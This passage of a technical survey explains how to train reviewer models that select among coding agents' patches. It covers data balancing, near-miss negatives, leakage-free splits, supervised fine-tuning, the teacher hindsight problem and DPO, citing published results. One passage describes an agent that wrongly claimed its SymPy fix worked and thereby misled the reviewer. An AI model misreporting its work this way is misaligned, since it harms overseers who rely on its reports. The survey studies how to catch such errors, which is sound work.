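| With the cap, at 2:1 | 130 | 65 | 195 |

At a 2:1 ratio, the team discards three quarters of the candidates it sampled and tested. The ratio experiment above held the total fixed, so it does not show that a small team should accept this loss. With only 800 candidates, 1:4 may well be the better choice.

The choice of incorrect candidates also matters. If the team draws 130 at random from the 555, about half will come from the 35 issues that the coder never solved. Shum and colleagues removed such issues because they suspected the tests were too strict or the descriptions too vague. The SWE-Gym audit found faulty tests most often on the tasks that a small model never solved, which supports their suspicion. Removing these issues also removes some that are just hard, but in the example it still leaves 275 incorrect candidates, enough for any ratio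 from 2:1 to 1:2.

Unsolved issues also let the reviewer learn to predict how hard an issue is instead of whether a patch is correct. A reviewer with only this skill would give every candidate for an issue the same score: high on the 10 easy issues, medium on the 55 mixed ones and low on the 35 unsolved ones. Its AUC over all 800 candidates would be high, at 0.83, but only 0.5 on the mixed issues alone. Because it would choose randomly among the candidates for each issue, its Best@8 would be 30.6%, the same as a single attempt.

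This may help explain why AUC and Best@32 sometimes disagree in the experiments by Shum and colleagues, who calculate AUC over all 16,000 trajectories at once. A team that mainly wants to select patches can discourage the shortcut by taking equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates from each issue that has both.

Some training methods need pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate for the same issue. The 55 mixed issues each have 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs, or 825 in all, and the other 45 issues have none. If the team takes one pair per mixed issue, it gets 55 pairs from 800 candidates.

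Mixed issues can be scarcer than this in practice. For the first stage of training, Hu and Chong took one success and one failure from every mixed issue, which gave 10,390 trajectories from 5,195 issues, out of roughly 41,000 issues available. More attempts per issue would probably yield more mixed issues, because a coder that fails five times may succeed on the sixth.

### Near misses

Many incorrect candidates are too easy to reject. Among the trajectories that Pan and colleagues sampled from GPT-4o and Claude, a quarter of the failures ended within 9 messages, while the shortest success took 13. A reviewer can reject those failures by length alone. The failures that matter in selection are patches that look finished but still have one fault.

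Reviewers trained without such near misses are much less accurate when tested on them. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained reviewers only on lists in which every incorrect program passed less than half of the tests, then tested them on lists in which the incorrect programs passed 70% to 90%. The accuracy of their best reviewer, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 88.0% to 66.8%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter reviewer fell from 74.8% to 53.1%. Random choice scores about 32% on both kinds of list. The drop from near misses was about five times as large as the drop from testing on programs by stronger coders.

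These results do not show how much of the gap would close if the training set included near misses. The harder lists may be difficult for any reviewer because their programs are more alike. Outside code review, though, *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible but incorrect answers taught language models much more than other incorrect answers did. During one phase of training, an extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one.

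A team can find near misses among short programs by the share of tests passed. For repository repairs, a better sign is that a patch passes all the pass-to-pass tests and some of the fail-to-pass tests. Near misses are also more likely to be mislabeled, because a patch that fails a single check may be correct and the test faulty, so their labels are the most worth auditing.

### How much data

Shum and colleagues trained reviewers on between 500 and 100,000 trajectories, sampled evenly from their coders and task collections. Best@k generally rose with k, the number of candidates the reviewer chose from, when the reviewer had trained on more than 20,000 trajectories, but it could fall when the reviewer had trained on fewer than 5,000. Selection improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and only slightly after that, although reviewers trained on larger sets still separated correct from incorrect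 trajectories more clearly and were better calibrated.

The fall at large k happens because an undertrained reviewer occasionally gives a very high score to a bad trajectory of a kind it has never seen, and one such score is enough to decide the selection. If each incorrect candidate independently has a 2% chance of getting such a score, the chance that at least one does is 8% with 4 incorrect candidates and 48% with 32.

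Small training sets do not always fail in this way. The reviewer that Pan and colleagues trained on 2,636 trajectories kept improving as the number of attempts rose to 16. Two thirds of its training examples came from the same coder it was judging, so it was probably given fewer unfamiliar trajectories than a reviewer for several coders would be.

A large set also takes a lot of sampling. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 trajectories to get about 100,000 usable ones, because many were incomplete, contained broken tool calls or came from issues that no trajectory solved.

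They also compared three collections of tasks. SWE-rebench, which an automated pipeline gathers from GitHub, was the best single source, with an AUC of 0.814 for Flash and 0.774 for Max. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, a collection built largely from artificial bugs, each scored about 0.78 for Flash and 0.74 for Max. Combining those two raised the AUCs to 0.813 and 0.772, nearly matching SWE-rebench. Combining all three gave the same Best@32 as SWE-rebench alone, 61.2% for Flash and 71.8% for Max, but slightly lower AUCs. The team still chose a mixture, mainly because it offered more data and often better calibration.

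### How much of the trajectory the reviewer sees

For a short program, the reviewer reads the problem and the code. For a repository repair, it can read either the final patch alone or the patch and the agent's trajectory, which includes the agent's commands, their outputs and the agent's comments on its own work.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) compares reviewers trained separately on each kind of input. When choosing among 26 attempts, the reviewer that saw the patch and the full trajectory picked a correct one on 42.8% of tasks. The figure was 41.4% for the reviewer that saw the same input without the agent's written thoughts, and 37.6% for the one that saw only the patch. The coder solved 34.4% of the tasks in one attempt. Most of the gain from adding the trajectory therefore came from parts other than the thoughts, such as the commands and their outputs, which may show whether the agent reproduced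 the bug and what happened when it ran its own checks.

The thoughts helped a little on average, but they can also mislead. In one incorrect repair to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the agent wrote that the fix worked and listed what it had achieved. The reviewer accepted the patch, and most of its attention to the trajectory went to these confident remarks, although attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model's answer. A team can guard against the problem by removing the thoughts, though this lowered the score by 1.4 points in this experiment.

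Full trajectories are long, and a trajectory that does not fit in the reviewer's context window gets no score, so the selector cannot choose it. Shum and colleagues measured the effect of the window's size:

| Context (tokens) | Trajectories scored | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

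The starting figure of 66.8% is about what Max achieves in a single attempt (67.0%), as expected when the reviewer can score almost nothing. Much of the rise therefore comes from the reviewer being able to score more trajectories, and is weak evidence of how well it judges them. This cannot explain the last step, where the share of scored trajectories grew by half a percentage point and Best@32 rose by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. That gain could be chance or a real benefit from training on longer examples.

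The right context window depends on how long the coder's trajectories are. Pan and colleagues could use a limit of 32,000 tokens because three quarters of their successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude were shorter than about 22,000. The same limit would exclude seven in eight of the trajectories in the table above. Hu and Chong lost 16% of their data by dropping trajectories that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no patch. If long trajectories tend to come from harder issues, filtering by length also makes the training set easier than the work the reviewer will face.

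A reviewer can also use information from outside the trajectory. Zeng and colleagues trained one that writes questions about a patch and searches the repository for answers before judging the patch. Its AUC was 0.783 with no questions and 0.810 with four, and asking six or eight gave no further gain. The reviewer also takes the developers' reference patch as input, so it can help produce training data but cannot choose a fix for a new bug, which has no reference patch.

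### Keeping training and test data apart

A reviewer's accuracy on the test set is a poor measure of how well it handles new bugs if it was trained on the same problems. The easiest way to make this mistake is to set aside test candidates at random. With eight candidates per issue and a fifth of all candidates set aside, almost every test candidate has others from the same issue in the training set. The reviewer may have learned from these that patches to one function passed and patches to another failed, so it can judge a test candidate by its resemblance to them.

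The remedy is to split the problems into training and test sets first, then put each candidate in the same set as its problem. Hu and Chong dropped trajectories that were too long or had no patch, then set aside 20% of their issues, with all the remaining trajectories for those issues, before choosing training examples. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also keep their training and test problems separate. The cap and the ratio then apply only to the training set. Hu and Chong left their test set unbalanced, and 66% of its trajectories pass, so a reviewer that always answered "correct" would be 66% accurate.

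Splitting by issue still leaves the same repositories in both the training and test sets. The reviewer can learn that patches to one project usually pass, or which of its modules are error-prone. If a training issue comes from a later version of the project than a test issue, its trajectory may also include code with the test issue's fix already applied.

Splitting by repository prevents this. Pan and colleagues chose 11 repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench, and *R2E-Gym* also excludes SWE-bench repositories. But repositories vary greatly in size. Pandas supplies nearly a third of the tasks in SWE-Gym and bokeh about 1%, so the choice of held-out projects changes both the amount of training data and the difficulty of the test. A team that combines collections also has to compare repository names across them, since two collections may draw on the same project.

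The right split between training and test data depends on how the reviewer will be used. A reviewer meant for unfamiliar projects needs to be tested on repositories that are not in its training set. A company that trains a reviewer on its own code can reasonably split by issue, as long as the test issues are newer than the training issues.

Test data can also influence the reviewer when the team uses it to choose the training setup. Shum and colleagues compared ratios, sources and context lengths on SWE-bench Verified, then reported the finished reviewer's main results on the same 500 tasks. When the options differ by only a few tasks, the best score is partly due to luck, so the final result will be slightly too high. Comparing the options on a separate validation set, with its own issues and preferably its own repositories, avoids this.

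## Supervised fine-tuning of a reviewer

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to turn labelled candidates into a reviewer. The model learns to produce either one word (YES or NO) or a written review that ends in the right verdict. Tests don't produce explanations, so a second model, called the teacher, usually writes these reviews. The teacher often sees the test result before it writes, but the reviewer won't have that result, which causes problems that one-word answers avoid.

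### Training on a single word

Pan and colleagues trained their reviewer on prompts that contain a full agent session, followed by the question of whether the agent resolved the user's request. They instructed the reviewer to consider whether the agent completed the main task, handled edge cases, left errors in the final solution and checked that it worked. The reviewer may answer only YES or NO.

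Shum and colleagues use the same format and calculate the training loss on the answer alone, so the model learns to judge the session and not to imitate it. For a prompt x with the right answer a, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the labelled trajectories.

When the reviewer judges a new candidate, the prompt stops just before the answer. The model assigns a log-probability to every possible next token, and the score uses only two of them, l_yes and l_no:

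$$r = \frac{\exp(l_{yes})}{\exp(l_{yes}) + \exp(l_{no})}$$

If the log-probabilities are −0.2 for YES and −1.8 for NO, the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.17, so the score is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.17), or about 0.83. The remaining probability, less than 2%, belongs to other tokens and doesn't affect the score.

With the same numbers, the loss is 0.2 if this candidate passed its tests and 1.8 if it failed. A reviewer that gave YES a probability of 0.99 for a failed candidate would have a loss of at least 4.6, so confident mistakes have the highest loss. The loss also pushes the score towards the actual pass rate of similar trajectories. If 70 of 100 very similar trajectories passed, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a 0.7 probability of YES.

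That frequency comes from the training set and may be different in use. Pan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but their coder solved only 20.6% of the benchmark tasks in one attempt. A score of 0.83 means odds of about 5 to 1 in a balanced set, and the coder's odds of success are about 0.26 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.56. (If the training set is unbalanced, we also have to divide by the odds of success in that set.) This correction assumes that the successes and failures in training resemble those in use. The correction doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it matters to a developer who wants to reject every patch with less than, say, a 70% chance of being correct.

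A reviewer trained this way takes little compute to run because it only reads the candidate and produces one token. The method also needs no teacher. Its main weakness is that each label carries very little information. The successful trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected from GPT-4o and Claude averaged about 18,600 tokens, and the label doesn't show which of those tokens mattered. A reviewer therefore needs many examples before its scores are reliable. In experiments by Shum and colleagues, the calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 training trajectories to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

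### The SWE-Gym verifier

The SWE-Gym verifier, built by Pan and colleagues, is the standard example of this method. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on the mixture of 2,636 trajectories described earlier, then used it to choose among their own coder's attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

| Attempts per task (k) | Solved by the chosen attempt (Best@k) | Solved by at least one attempt (Pass@k) |
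|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 37.8% |
| 16 | 32.0% | 42.8% |

With sixteen attempts, the reviewer's choices solved 160 tasks, compared with 103 for a single attempt and 214 for a perfect selector. The reviewer closed a little over half of that gap with eight attempts as well as with sixteen. The comparison with random choice is only approximate, because the coder made its first attempt at temperature 0, where output is nearly deterministic, and the others at 0.5, where it varies more.

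Pan and colleagues got these results with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 25 million numbers. LoRA trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they contain 640,000 numbers, about 2.6% as many as W.

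At k = 8, the LoRA reviewer reached 29.8% and a fully fine-tuned one reached 27.2%, a difference of 13 tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA acted as regularisation, limiting how closely the model could fit its training examples. That is plausible, since a 32-billion-parameter model can easily memorise 2,636 labels. However, the LoRA run also made at most two passes over the data, compared with up to five for full fine-tuning, and stopping earlier has a similar effect. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it suggests that a team with a few thousand examples should start with LoRA and few passes, which also takes less compute.

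The team trained two more reviewers for MoatlessTools, the agent with a fixed workflow. These reviewers read the issue, the relevant pieces of code, and the code before and after the patch, and also answered with one word. Choosing among eight attempts at each of 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 7-billion-parameter reviewer raised a 7-billion-parameter coder's success rate from 10.0% to 13.3%, and a 32-billion-parameter reviewer raised a 32-billion-parameter coder's rate from 19.7% to 26.3%. With either coder, results from the smaller reviewer stopped improving after four attempts, while those from the larger one were still improving at eight.

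The SWE-Gym verifier did much worse on newer coders. When Shum and colleagues used it to choose among 32 attempts, the success rate was 51.2% with Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 65.4% with Qwen3-Coder-Max, slightly lower than the 51.6% and 67.0% for single attempts by the same coders. The verifier's scores were also poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.223 and 0.283.

The SWE-Gym verifier's AUC for these coders was 0.776 and 0.752, nearly as high as the 0.783 and 0.768 of the reviewer that Shum and colleagues built, whose choices succeeded 62.0% and 74.6% of the time. One likely reason the two differed in selection despite similar AUCs is that AUC over all trajectories also depends on telling easy issues from hard ones. Another is that the SWE-Gym verifier can read only 32,000 tokens, and most of the trajectories in the context-length experiment are longer.

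Zeng and colleagues also tested the SWE-Gym verifier on a balanced set of 500 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, a benchmark in several programming languages. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.610 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.537 on Multi-SWE-bench Flash. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model not trained as a reviewer, scored 0.759 and 0.595.

These results are a reason not to reuse an old reviewer on a new coder, but the one-word target probably didn't cause them. Shum and colleagues trained their reviewer with the same target and scoring formula, but used a newer base model, up to 100,000 trajectories and a context window of 256,000 tokens.

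### Training on a written review

A written review is a longer target, and the model learns every token of it. If the review y has T tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The model learns from every token of an example review, so one example can show it where the fault is and why it matters. But the loss weights all tokens equally. In a 150-token review, the verdict is one of 150 terms in the loss, and the others reward the model for sounding like the teacher. The model can therefore learn to write reviews that have the right tone and structure but miss the bug.

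In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can copy the form of a teacher's reviews much better than the teacher's judgement. They trained a different kind of reviewer, which reads a coding agent's unfinished trajectory every few steps and advises the agent on what to do next. The teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, checked each trajectory for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and then wrote general guidance. The researchers discarded badly formatted reviews but kept reviews from failed tasks, arguing that success depends more on the coder than on the advice.

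Another language model then judged 132 reviews. It rated 67% of the teacher's reviews as pointing in the right direction and giving specific guidance, compared with 29% of the fine-tuned model's. Of the fine-tuned model's other reviews, 53% of the total pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. The fine-tuned model was much closer to the teacher at naming the type of error, where the 12 categories limit the possible answers.

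The training still helped. All six coding agents solved more tasks with advice from a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reviewer than with advice from an untrained reviewer of the same size, by between 1.2 and 14.4 percentage points. So vague reviews can help an agent that has taken a wrong approach. A selector needs more specific reviews, because two patches for the same bug may differ in a single condition.

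### How DARS built its reviews

*DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example of training on written reviews for patch selection. Its coding agent returns to important decisions, such as an edit, and tries a different action, producing several patches for each issue. A reviewer then compares the patches and picks one.

The training data came from 80,000 public trajectories on about 3,000 issues from 1,077 repositories. None of these issues are in SWE-bench Lite, the benchmark for the final test. The researchers reduced each trajectory to its bug fix by deleting scripts written to reproduce the bug, documentation changes and temporary files. After they removed duplicates, 42,000 patches remained, of which 7,300 passed the tests and 34,700 failed.

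GPT-4o wrote a review of every patch. Its prompt contained the issue, the patch, the overall result, and the output of the tests for both the bug and older features. The main text of *DARS* lists three rubrics for judging an attempt: how well it reproduces the bug, whether it fixes the bug, and whether it could introduce new bugs. The prompts in the appendix contain only the last two, each scored from 0 to 2. This makes sense for patches without their reproduction scripts, since a reviewer couldn't judge how well they reproduce the bug.

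Aggarwal and colleagues then combined the patches for each issue into groups of two to six, to match the number of patches their agent usually produces. Before choosing the failed patches, they sorted them into buckets by which tests they failed. Suppose that of an issue's 20 failed patches, 15 don't fix the bug at all, three fix only part of it, and two fix it but break an older feature. Three patches drawn at random would include all three kinds of failure only 8% of the time, while one patch from each bucket always would. Sampling by bucket also includes more near misses, which are the most useful for training a reviewer.

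Each group also needs a correct patch. Agents had solved only 837 of the roughly 3,000 issues, so the researchers used the project developers' own patches for the rest. This may have created a shortcut, since a reviewer can learn to prefer patches that look as if a person wrote them. That preference is useless when every patch comes from the same agent.

The resulting dataset had 150,000 training examples, with about 500 million tokens in total. The researchers used it to fine-tune models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of them Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. They trained with LoRA for one pass over the data.

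All the training described in *DARS* is supervised fine-tuning, although the paper sometimes uses the language of preference learning. Its introduction refers to "preference-optimized models", and it calls the groups of good and bad patches preference data. The appendix mentions direct preference optimisation only as a method that other researchers have used, and the paper reports no run with it. Its results are therefore evidence about supervised training on written reviews, not evidence for preference optimisation.

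### What the training achieved

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the reviewers on patches that four coding models wrote for the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. The table gives the share of issues solved by the patch the reviewer chose, before and after the reviewer was fine-tuned. Each column is for one coding model, and the last row is the ceiling.

| Reviewer | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
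|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.0 → 33.3 | 26.3 → 26.3 | 26.7 → 27.0 | 35.7 → 38.7 |
| 14B | 35.7 → 37.0 | 27.0 → 27.7 | 26.3 → 27.7 | 39.7 → 41.7 |
| 32B | 36.0 → 36.7 | 29.7 → 29.0 | 28.0 → 28.7 | 41.3 → 42.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, untuned | 37.0 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| At least one correct patch | 43.3 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 55.0 |

Fine-tuning helped in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the gains were small. Aggarwal and colleagues report an average increase of 2.6% relative to the starting score, which is 0.9 percentage points, or fewer than three issues out of 300. The largest gain was three points, for the 7-billion-parameter reviewer on Claude's patches.

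These averages understate how much fine-tuning improved the reviewer's choices, because in about 40% of cases every patch for the issue was correct, so any choice was correct. With those cases excluded, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.2 points on average. The 14-billion-parameter reviewer gained the most (5.2 points) and the 32-billion-parameter reviewer the least (1.4 points).

The 32-billion-parameter reviewer's success rate on patches from Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 29.7% to 29.0%, a loss of two issues. A change this small could easily be due to chance, but so could most of that reviewer's gains on the other coders, which were also about two issues each.

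More disappointingly, DeepSeek R1 made the best selections overall without any training on the new data. On Claude's patches it reached 47.0%, 15 issues more than the best fine-tuned reviewer. It also led on Gemini 1.5 Pro's patches, tied with the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter reviewer on GPT-4o's, and came second by one issue on Gemini 2.0 Flash's. R1 is far larger than the fine-tuned models, so this isn't a fair test of the training method. But for a team that only wants good selections, switching to a stronger model helped more than fine-tuning on 150,000 examples. GPT-5.4's lead over the SWE-Gym verifier suggests the same.

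The teacher, GPT-4o, may have limited what the reviewers could learn. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested it as a reviewer without access to test results. In the harder comparison, which leaves out issues where every patch was correct, it chose a correct patch 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the coding model. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better on all four sets of patches even before fine-tuning. They were therefore learning from a weaker judge, although it had seen the test results when it taught them.

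Another possible cause is the length of the critiques. The prompt asked GPT-4o for a critique of fewer than 100 words, while the models trained on its critiques normally reason at length before they answer. This training may have shortened their reasoning, but *DARS* does not test this.

### The hindsight problem

The prompt gave GPT-4o, the teacher model, the test results and required a positive critique for a patch that solved the issue and a negative one for a patch that didn't. It also included the instruction to "analyze as if status and test results were unknown", so GPT-4o had to write as though it had worked out the verdict it had been given.

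Knowing the test results is useful when it leads the teacher to a fault that anyone could find from the code alone. If a patch fails a test with an empty list, the teacher can look for the line that assumes at least one element and explain why it breaks. The reviewer can learn to look for the same kind of assumption.

In other cases, nothing in the code or the issue explains the failure. In the pandas task described earlier, the tests accept only one wording of a deprecation warning, and the bug report doesn't give it. A teacher told that the patch failed still has to criticise something, so it may call a good warning unclear. The reviewer then learns to make this complaint about good code. Every wrong label has the same effect, and the damage is greater than with a one-word target because the reviewer learns a false reason as well as a false verdict.

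Even when the labels are right, imitating such reviews leads to a particular kind of overconfidence. The teacher's review depends on the candidate x and the label, but the reviewer sees only x. A reviewer that imitated the teacher perfectly would therefore write reviews with probability

$$p(\text{review} \mid x) = \sum_{\text{label}} p(\text{label} \mid x)\; p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{review} \mid x, \text{label})$$

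The reviewer would, in effect, guess the label first and then write a justification for it. If a patch had a 70% chance of being correct, as far as anyone can tell from the code, the reviewer would praise it in 70% of its reviews and criticise it in the other 30%. In the training data, praise always comes before YES and criticism before NO, so each review would end in a nearly certain verdict. The 70% would show up only in the average over many reviews.

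This makes selection noisier. Suppose a second patch has a 40% chance of being correct, and the reviewer writes one review of each. The first patch gets the better verdict 42% of the time, the second 12%, and they tie 46%. If a coin toss settles the ties, the reviewer picks the first patch, which is more likely to be correct, 65% of the time. A reviewer with the same knowledge that wrote no review and scored each patch only by its probability of answering YES would give them 0.7 and 0.4, and would pick the first patch every time.

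Real reviewers don't imitate perfectly, and writing a critique can help a model notice things it would otherwise miss. *ExecuCritic* (2026) has its reviewer write a short critique and then computes the score from the probabilities of the pass and fail verdicts that follow. These scores were better calibrated than those from predicting a number directly. But after learning from a teacher's critiques, its reviewer also trains on the actual test results of new programs, which could correct the overconfidence that imitation causes.

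Teachers can also keep their own mistaken view after seeing the correct answer, as critics sometimes did in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), a study of agents that learn from feedback on their answers. The researchers then required the critic to restate the correct answer and give its verdict before any explanation, and found the resulting critiques noticeably better. However, a code reviewer that learns to give its verdict first can't use the explanation to reach it.

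### Restricting what the teacher may write

One response is to let the teacher use the answer to find a fault but control what it passes on. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) applies this approach to judging research proposals. The teacher knows how each project turned out and uses this to improve the student's scoring rules, but each rule can use only information in the proposal. The student does not receive the teacher's private explanations. For code, the equivalent would be that the teacher may use a test failure to find a bug, but the review must rely on evidence from the issue and the code.

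Requiring quotations makes part of this rule easy to enforce. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), the critic knows that a student's answer is wrong and has a correct solution to compare it with. For each error, it must quote up to ten words exactly from where the student's reasoning goes wrong. The prompt shows the student's solution before the correct one, to discourage the critic from quoting the wrong text.

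A team could require a code reviewer's teacher to quote the faulty line in the same way, and a simple program could check that the line exists in the patch. This would remove reviews that criticise something outside the patch, but it wouldn't show that the quoted line is at fault. In the pandas example, the teacher could quote the harmless warning and still pass the check.

### Keeping only correct blind verdicts

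A stronger safeguard is to hide the test result from the teacher. The teacher reviews the candidate and gives a verdict, and the team keeps the review only if the verdict matches the execution label. This way, the label doesn't influence how the teacher writes the review.

Zeng and colleagues built the training data for *Dockerless* this way. Their teacher, GLM-5, wrote questions about each patch, searched the repository for answers and then judged the patch without access to its test results. They kept only the runs with a correct verdict and removed searches with fewer than 4 or more than 30 steps. The teacher had the developers' reference patch, which is a large hint, but the finished reviewer also gets the reference patch as input.

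The reviewer, a 9-billion-parameter model, reached an AUC of 0.810 on the SWE-bench Verified trajectories. GLM-5 reached 0.732 without additional training or the question-and-search procedure. This shows that the method as a whole works well, but it is weaker evidence for the filter, because the main experiments include no reviewer trained on unfiltered reviews or on reviews written with hindsight. The search for evidence also accounts for some of the result.

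The filter's most obvious weakness is that it keeps reviews whose verdicts are right by luck. Suppose a teacher analyzes 60 of 100 patches correctly and guesses on the other 40, getting half of those right. The filter keeps 80 reviews, and a quarter of them are lucky guesses. Checking a yes-or-no verdict can't by itself prevent the reviewer from learning from lucky matches, although Zeng and colleagues say their filter does.

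Guesses are less likely to pass a filter that uses more detailed labels. *DeepCritic* (2025) trains reviewers of mathematical solutions and keeps a solution's critiques only if the verdict on every step is right. A teacher that guessed on each of ten steps would pass this filter once in 1,024 tries. The teacher also gets a second attempt at each critique, which saves some examples that the filter would otherwise discard. The function-level labels described earlier could be used in the same way for programs.

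Filtering also changes the mix of examples. A teacher that recognises 90% of correct patches but only 50% of incorrect ones would turn a balanced set of 2,000 candidates into 900 correct and 500 incorrect. The team can restore the ratio afterwards, but it can't easily replace the incorrect patches that the teacher accepted, which are often nearly correct. But the filter also removes some mislabelled patches, since a good teacher's verdict will differ from a faulty test's result.

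A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful review either. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a harder test, which a critique passes if a model given that critique revises its answer correctly. Vague or irrelevant critiques can still pass when the model would have corrected itself anyway, so a second check covers the critique's relevance and its usefulness as guidance. For code, the first check means rerunning the tests on a revised patch, which is practical while a team is building a training set because the environments already exist.

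### Contrasting a success with a failure

The teacher can also compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue, which focuses it on the differences that could explain the results. Hu and Chong had GPT-5.5 do this and then rewrote its comparisons as reviews of single trajectories. They did not measure the benefit by training a second reviewer on reviews written without comparisons.

The comparison doesn't remove hindsight, because the teacher sees a second attempt that the reviewer won't have. If a review says that a patch "misses the second call site", the teacher may have noticed that call site only because the other patch changed it. A reviewer that can search the repository could still find the call site, so the criticism is fair in that case, but it is a guess if the reviewer sees only the patch.

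Testing these remedies directly would take fairly few resources. A team could have the same teacher review one set of patches with the test results, without those results, and in contrasting pairs. It could then train a separate reviewer on each kind of review, using the same number of reviews for each, train a fourth on the YES and NO labels alone, and compare all four on new issues.

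## Preference optimisation for reviewers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a reviewer only on examples to copy. If the fine-tuned reviewer still accepts many faulty patches, it doesn't learn from those mistakes. Preference optimisation uses these mistakes in training by pairing bad outputs with better ones.

Papers use the term "preference training" for three procedures. The first trains a reviewer on pairs of reviews of the same code, where one review has the right verdict and the other the wrong one. The second trains a scoring model on pairs of programs to give the better program the higher score. The third also uses pairs of programs, but trains the coder to write more code like the better one. Training a coder doesn't produce a reviewer, but the experiments on coders show most clearly how preference optimisation can go wrong.

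### The DPO loss

Let x be a prompt with the task and the candidate, y_w the preferred review and y_l the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the reviewer in training gives to a whole review, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before DPO, usually the model after SFT. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred review has become since DPO began, and the second measures the same for the rejected review. The margin is the first logarithm minus the second. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the margin, scaled by the constant β, into a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β allows the reviewer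 to drift further from the frozen copy.

The two models are identical when training starts, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred review then rises by 4 and the log-probability of the rejected review falls by 6. The margin is now 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. The loss flattens as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the reviewer still gets wrong or barely separates.

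### Building a pair from a test result

Suppose a patch to a date parser fails its tests because it crashes on an empty string. The team asks the fine-tuned reviewer for eight reviews of the patch without showing it the test result. Five reviews call the patch correct and three call it incorrect. Because the patch failed its tests, the team can pair one of the three, as the preferred review, with one of the five, as the rejected review. For a patch that passes, the preferred review is one that calls it correct. If all eight reviews agree, the patch yields no pair.

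The three reviews with the right verdict may not be equally good. One might point out the empty string, while another complains about a variable name and the third describes a bug that doesn't exist. All three verdicts match the test result, so it can't be used to rank the reviews. A language model that sees the test output could choose the review whose criticism matches the failure. This is safer than letting a teacher who has seen the output write the review, because the reviewer wrote all three without knowing the result.

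The team also needs to balance the pairs. If the reviewer accepts nearly every passing patch and half of the failing ones, most of the usable pairs will come from failing patches. The preferred review in each of those pairs ends in "incorrect", so the reviewer can reduce its loss by rejecting every patch. Using equal numbers of pairs from passing and failing patches removes this incentive.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem here than in SFT. When a faulty test rejects a correct patch, DPO makes the mistaken review more likely and also makes the accurate one less likely.

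### DPO for a reviewer that guides an agent

Gandhi and colleagues used DPO on their 4-billion-parameter reviewer, whose advice to coding agents was often too vague after SFT. To create pairs, they had the fine-tuned reviewer write ten reviews at each point where it would normally give advice. Claude Opus 4.6, also the teacher for SFT, chose the best and worst of the ten. The researchers kept a pair only if the guidance was both correct and clear in the best review but not in the worst. They did not use tests to choose the reviews or filter the pairs.

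The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that six coding agents solved with different reviewers.

| Coding agent | No reviewer | 4B, untrained | 4B, SFT | 4B, SFT + DPO | 8B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
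| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

DPO improved the results of all six agents by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points over SFT alone, with an average gain of 2.5. SFT had added an average of 5.9 points over the untrained reviewer. The smallest DPO gains, of 0.6 points, amount to three tasks out of 500 and could easily be chance. Gandhi and colleagues tested statistical significance only against having no reviewer. They also did not compare DPO with further SFT on the preferred reviews, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.

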